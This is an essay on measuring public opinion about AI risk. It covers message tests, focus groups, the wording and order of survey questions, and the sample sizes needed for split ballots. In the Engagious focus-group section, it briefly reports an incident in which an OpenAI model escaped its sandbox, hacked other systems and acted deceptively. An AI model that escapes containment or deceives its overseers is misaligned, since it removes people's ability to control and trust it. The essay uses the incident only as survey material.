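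Trippenbach and colleagues note that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced no mass movement, although around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They blame three habits of mind. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and pay less attention to things they can't connect with their own lives. By contrast, searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing in late August 2025, when the press reported a loss that parents can easily imagine, the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

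Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. They conclude that campaigns should begin with familiar harms, because this would make AI a higher public priority and so create demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers.

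The test supports the advice about messages better than it supports the psychological explanation behind it. Extinction messages could do badly because they remind people of death, or because people don't believe them. Trippenbach and colleagues mention an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion by depicting a nuclear war. They answer that people knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities. That is a good answer, but it suggests that audiences can face the thought of mass death when the danger has a precedent.

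A more practical objection is that support won on one harm may not carry over to policies aimed at another. A parent alarmed by chatbots that encourage suicide will want age limits and better safeguards for children, while a worker afraid of losing a job will want retraining or limits on automation. Congress could meet both demands without having any model tested for its ability to help make a bioweapon. The parent and the worker might then lose interest, and the campaign would have raised AI's salience without reducing the danger that some of its organisers fear most.

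There is some reason to expect support to carry over from one AI harm to another. People who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about others, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms. But Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the opposite effect, in which concern about everyday harms increases both worry about catastrophe and support for policies to address it.

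A single law could also address several harms. In another AI Policy Institute question, 73% preferred new data centres with AI guardrails, while 6% preferred new data centres without AI rules. The guardrails in the question could include both protections against extreme risks and retraining for workers. Such a package might attract people with different fears, but the result doesn't show whether they would still support the safety rules if Congress dropped the retraining.

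The consultancy Engagious got a rather different result when it tested messages about catastrophe in focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a client, but describes the aim as finding a persuasive case for safety guardrails. In the first round, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

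For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. This fits the idea that people need a precedent, and suggests campaigners don't have to avoid talking about catastrophe altogether. Engagious still recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, as Trippenbach and colleagues do, but it disagrees with them about whether campaigners can then raise catastrophic risks.

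Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed several things between the rounds. In the new script, it also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. The incident may therefore explain only part of the improvement. Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress but describes it as full of weak arguments, so the participants may never have heard the best case for that view.

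Participants in the first round supported six policies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The measures Engagious recommends include government tests of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation". If most voters reason the same way, campaigners can win support for a kill switch without convincing them that AI might end humanity.

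## How could a survey tell the risks apart?

Support for a kill switch doesn't show which danger people have in mind. To find out how many people fear AI-assisted bioweapons and how many fear losing control of AI, a pollster has to ask about each one. For three harms, eight questions are enough: one open-ended, one general and two about each harm.

| Step | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What, if anything, worries you about artificial intelligence? | In the respondent's own words |
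| 2 | Over the next ten years, how large will the risks of artificial intelligence be for people in the United States? | Very small, small, medium, large, very large, not sure |
| 3 | How likely is this harm in the next ten years? (three harms, in random order) | Less than 1%, 1% to 10%, 11% to 50%, more than 50%, not sure |
| 4 | If it happened, how much harm would it do to people in the United States? (straight after each likelihood question) | Very little, some, a lot, catastrophic, not sure |

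### The order of the questions

The open-ended question has to come before any question that names a harm. According to Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions*, people are much more likely to mention something in an open-ended answer if an earlier question raised it. That may be why the loss of abilities was the most common reason people gave Pew for rating AI's risks high.

A list can't replace the open-ended question. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who saw a list of five options, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. In the second group, 43% gave an answer that wasn't on the list, compared with 8% of those who saw it.

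Including the words "if anything" in an open-ended question about AI worries lets people say that nothing worries them. A follow-up such as "How would that happen?" would help tell the risks apart, because a person who writes "control" could mean weak regulation or rogue machines.

The general question comes next because rating specific harms first could change the general rating. In a December 2008 poll by Pew Research Center, 88% of people who had just rated President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. The order made little difference to Bush's own rating. If AI questions work the same way, asking the general question before the specific ones avoids this effect and barely changes the specific ratings.

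The harms then appear one at a time in random order. Earlier questions can still influence the answers, but random order spreads that influence evenly across the harms. A list on which people tick everything that worries them would be quicker, and Anthropic's survey of 20 harms began with one. But an item's position can affect how many people tick it. Pew Research Center (2019) found an average effect of three points across 21 of its surveys, and describes one list where the effect was 15.

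### Likelihood, severity and "not sure"

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows why likelihood and severity need separate questions. It asked Americans how likely various dangers were to occur within ten years, then how large the impact would be. The table gives percentages of respondents.

| Danger | Chance above 60% | Impact severe or catastrophic |
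|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyber attacks | 62 | 61 |
| Use of weapons of mass destruction | 33 | 69 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 28 | 35 |

A single question about concern might have shown equal concern about cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, even though people thought cyber attacks were much more likely and weapons of mass destruction would be somewhat worse.

The AI item is a poor example to follow. It describes "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", which combines three kinds of harm and already implies the harm is large. Even so, 22% said the impact would be minimal or minor. Some of them probably hadn't taken in the description. A pollster who wants to ask about severity should leave it out of the description of the harm.

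Zhang and Dafoe attached percentages to their answer options, so that "somewhat likely" meant a 60% to 80% chance. This is worth copying, but their lowest band covered everything below 5%. A 4% chance of a bioweapon attack is vastly different from a one-in-a-million chance, so the model questionnaire has a band below 1%. However, people may take the options as a hint about which answers are normal, and half of the questionnaire's options are at or below 10%.

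Many pollsters leave out a "don't know" option because research from around 1990 suggested that it lets people avoid the effort of forming an opinion. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) tested the option's effect on 4,810 Americans, half of whom could answer "don't know" to eight political questions. The option changed the balance of opinion on only some issues, usually by one to three points. The effect was largest among people who knew little about politics and on issues that get little attention. People who had the option and still gave an opinion were also surer of their answers.

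AI-assisted bioweapons are probably an issue of that kind. Suppose that 20% of people have no idea whether an attack is likely, and that 10% of the rest think it is. If the survey offers only "likely" and "unlikely", and those without an opinion guess at random, the share saying "likely" becomes

$$0.8\times 10+0.2\times 50=18\%$$

which is nearly double the 10% among people with an opinion. The effects that Elkjær and Wlezien found were much smaller, but they asked mostly about familiar subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage.

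### One vague question rewritten as three

"How concerned are you about AI risks?" leaves open all six details that a question about harm can fix. Three likelihood questions could replace it:

- Bioweapons: "How likely is it that, in the next ten years, someone will attack people in the United States with a biological weapon that AI helped them make?"
- Loss of control: "How likely is it that, in the next ten years, an AI system will harm people in the United States and nobody will be able to shut it down?"
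- Job loss: "How likely is it that, ten years from now, fewer people in the United States will have jobs because of AI?"

| Detail | Bioweapons | Loss of control | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A person using AI | An AI system | AI, but not who uses it |
| Kind of harm | A biological attack | Open | Fewer people in work |
| Who suffers | People in the US | People in the US | Workers in the US |
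| How bad | Separate question | Separate question | Separate question |
| When | Within ten years | Within ten years | In ten years' time |
| How likely | The respondent's answer | The respondent's answer | The respondent's answer |

The loss-of-control question still combines two ideas, that an AI system does harm and that nobody can stop it. Someone who thinks only the harm is likely may give a high answer anyway. But splitting the question would lose the combination that distinguishes loss of control from an ordinary accident. The word "nobody" is also very strict, since it excludes a system that engineers shut down after a week of damage.

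"AI systems will escape human control" would have been shorter and more obvious, but "escape" suggests a prisoner or an animal with a will of its own. Such words can change people's answers. In a 2005 Pew Research Center survey, 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting them assist patients in "committing suicide".

In the bioweapons question, "helped" could mean anything from designing a virus to translating a laboratory manual. Some people may also give a high answer because they expect bioterrorism with or without AI. To answer the job question, people have to separate the effect of AI from that of a recession or an ageing population, and some will count the jobs AI eliminates but not the ones it creates.

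A more specific question can get a higher number than a general one. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. The other half were offered "the war on terrorism" instead of foreign policy, and 52% chose it, even though it is only one part of foreign policy. So researchers can't estimate general worry simply by adding up the answers to specific questions.

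The three questions also no longer measure concern, so a pollster who wants to measure it can add "How worried are you about this?" after each pair.

### Interviews before the survey

Faults like these are easier to find by talking to people than by rereading the questions. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone a draft question, then explores how they understood it and chose their answer. *Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, recommends follow-up questions about each step of answering, such as what a term means to the person, how they remembered something, how sure they are and how they picked an answer.

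For the loss-of-control question, an interviewer could ask "What sort of AI system were you picturing?" and "What would it mean for nobody to be able to shut it down?" If several people describe a phone app that freezes, the wording needs to change. The interviewer should also ask how people chose between "less than 1%" and "1% to 10%", because some may treat both as "no".

These studies usually involve 20 to 50 people, whom researchers choose for their characteristics and not at random. A study of AI questions should include people who never use AI, since *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research, warns that surveys focused on users leave out everyone else. If one person in ten misunderstands a question, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen people will do so is

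$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

and with 50 people it is above 99%. A hand-picked group won't match these figures exactly, but they show why so few interviews can be useful. They can't show how common a misunderstanding is. Second Raven's interviews had a different purpose, since they came after a poll and produced percentages.

Experts can check whether a question describes a realistic danger, which ordinary respondents can't. Li and colleagues had eight specialists in responsible AI review the failures in their scenarios before the survey. A biologist could do the same for the bioweapons question. After revising the wording, the pollster would interview a few new people and then try the whole questionnaire on a small online sample.

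### A split ballot and how many people it needs

Interviews can suggest that "escape" is a loaded word, but only a split ballot can show whether it changes the results. Half of the sample would get "nobody will be able to shut it down" and the other half "it will escape human control", with the rest of the question unchanged. The pollster should decide in advance which result to compare, such as the share who put the chance above 10%, because comparing five unrelated results at the usual 5% level gives about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

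The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For shares near 50%, the number for each version is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A difference of five points ($d=0.05$) takes about 1,570 people per version, and one of ten points about 390. Halving the difference quadruples the sample. Fewer people are enough when the shares are far from 50%, and telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 per version.

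A poll of 1,000 people has only 500 for each version of the question, so it can reliably detect differences of about nine points or more. If the true difference is five points, the poll has about a 35% chance of detecting it, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter. A poll that does detect this five-point difference will exaggerate it, because a measured difference must reach about six points to be significant.

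Weighting the answers to match the population increases the number of people needed to detect a difference between versions. In the Annenberg survey, weighting made the margin of error about 1.3 times as wide. With the same increase, detecting a five-point difference would take about 2,650 people per version. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the unweighted groups, which is a fair comparison because people are randomly assigned to them, but the result then describes the sample and may not hold for the whole country.

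A cheaper solution is to repeat the split in several polls. Three polls of 1,000 people would give 1,500 per version, almost enough to detect a five-point difference. Testing whether the wording affects Republicans five points more than Democrats would take roughly four times as many people, which is beyond most polling budgets.

### What better questions cost

When a survey changes a question, the answers from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives an example from a Census Bureau survey of businesses. Until October 2025, the survey asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November, the Bureau changed this to "any of its business functions", and the share saying yes rose from about 10% to 17%. Someone who saw only the graph would think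 that AI use itself had jumped within weeks.

The new question was better because firms often use AI in marketing or administration. But giving half of the sample the old wording for a while would have preserved the trend. Pew could have preserved its trend the same way when it changed its wording after 2021.

Asking about the likelihood and severity of 20 harms takes 40 questions, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that tired respondents give hasty answers. Zhang and Dafoe gave each person only five dangers, drawn at random from 15. Of their 2,000 respondents, 573 rated AI, which raised the simple margin of error from 2.2 points to 4.1. That loss of precision seems acceptable if people would otherwise answer 30 questions about all 15 dangers without reading them.

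Definitions help people understand a question, but they can also give people fears they didn't have before. For this reason, the model questionnaire doesn't define AI or explain how a chatbot might help someone make a pathogen. Even so, people who hadn't heard of that danger will learn of it from the bioweapons question. A pollster could end by asking whether people had heard of it before the survey. Some would wrongly say yes, like the people who claimed to know the politician Ipsos made up, but the answers would still give a rough idea of how many people were reacting to something new.

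### Validated measures and regular tracking

Dreksler and colleagues recommend that researchers develop and share validated measures, which are sets of questions tested to see whether they measure what they should. They also recommend combining several questions into one score, which only 35% of the AI surveys in their database did. Psychologists have published several scales, including one on the threats of AI, but Dreksler and colleagues say the practical benefits aren't yet clear.

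*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, uses two sets of four questions tested in earlier research. One set measures the benefits people expect from AI, and the other measures the risks, covering social, economic, political and existential dangers. The study combines the risk answers into one score, which can show which people or countries are more worried. But someone who fears only unemployment would get the same score as someone who fears only extinction, if their fears were equally strong. To tell the risks apart, researchers would have to publish the answers to each question as well as the score.

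The review also calls for governments and other funders to pay for long-running surveys that repeat the same questions. Germany had a monthly survey of 1,000 people from 2020 to 2024, and Britain has had several government trackers. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no such tracker in the United States. That is a little harsh, since Pew had by then asked in four surveys whether people were more concerned or excited. But a single general question can't show which fears are growing. Adding AI questions to established studies such as the European Social Survey, as the review suggests, would probably be cheaper than starting new ones.

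They also want researchers to publish their data. Only 17% of the publications in the database provided raw data, and 16% provided a codebook explaining it. With raw data, anyone could check how many of the people who fear job loss also fear loss of control, instead of working out the smallest possible overlap from published totals.

### Checks for a headline figure

- Find the full question, its answer options and anything people read beforehand. If the pollster hasn't published them, don't rely on the figure.
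- See which answers the headline counts. "Concerned" often includes people who said "somewhat".
- Check whether people were giving a feeling, a probability or an opinion about what the government should do.
- Look for "not sure" and a middle option, and for how many people chose them.
- Read the questions that came just before.
- If the headline reports a change, make sure that the wording, the question order and the method (telephone or online) stayed the same.
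- For a figure about one group, find out how many people were in it. With 200 people, the margin of error is at least seven points for a share near 50%.
- See who paid for the poll and whether they published all the questions.
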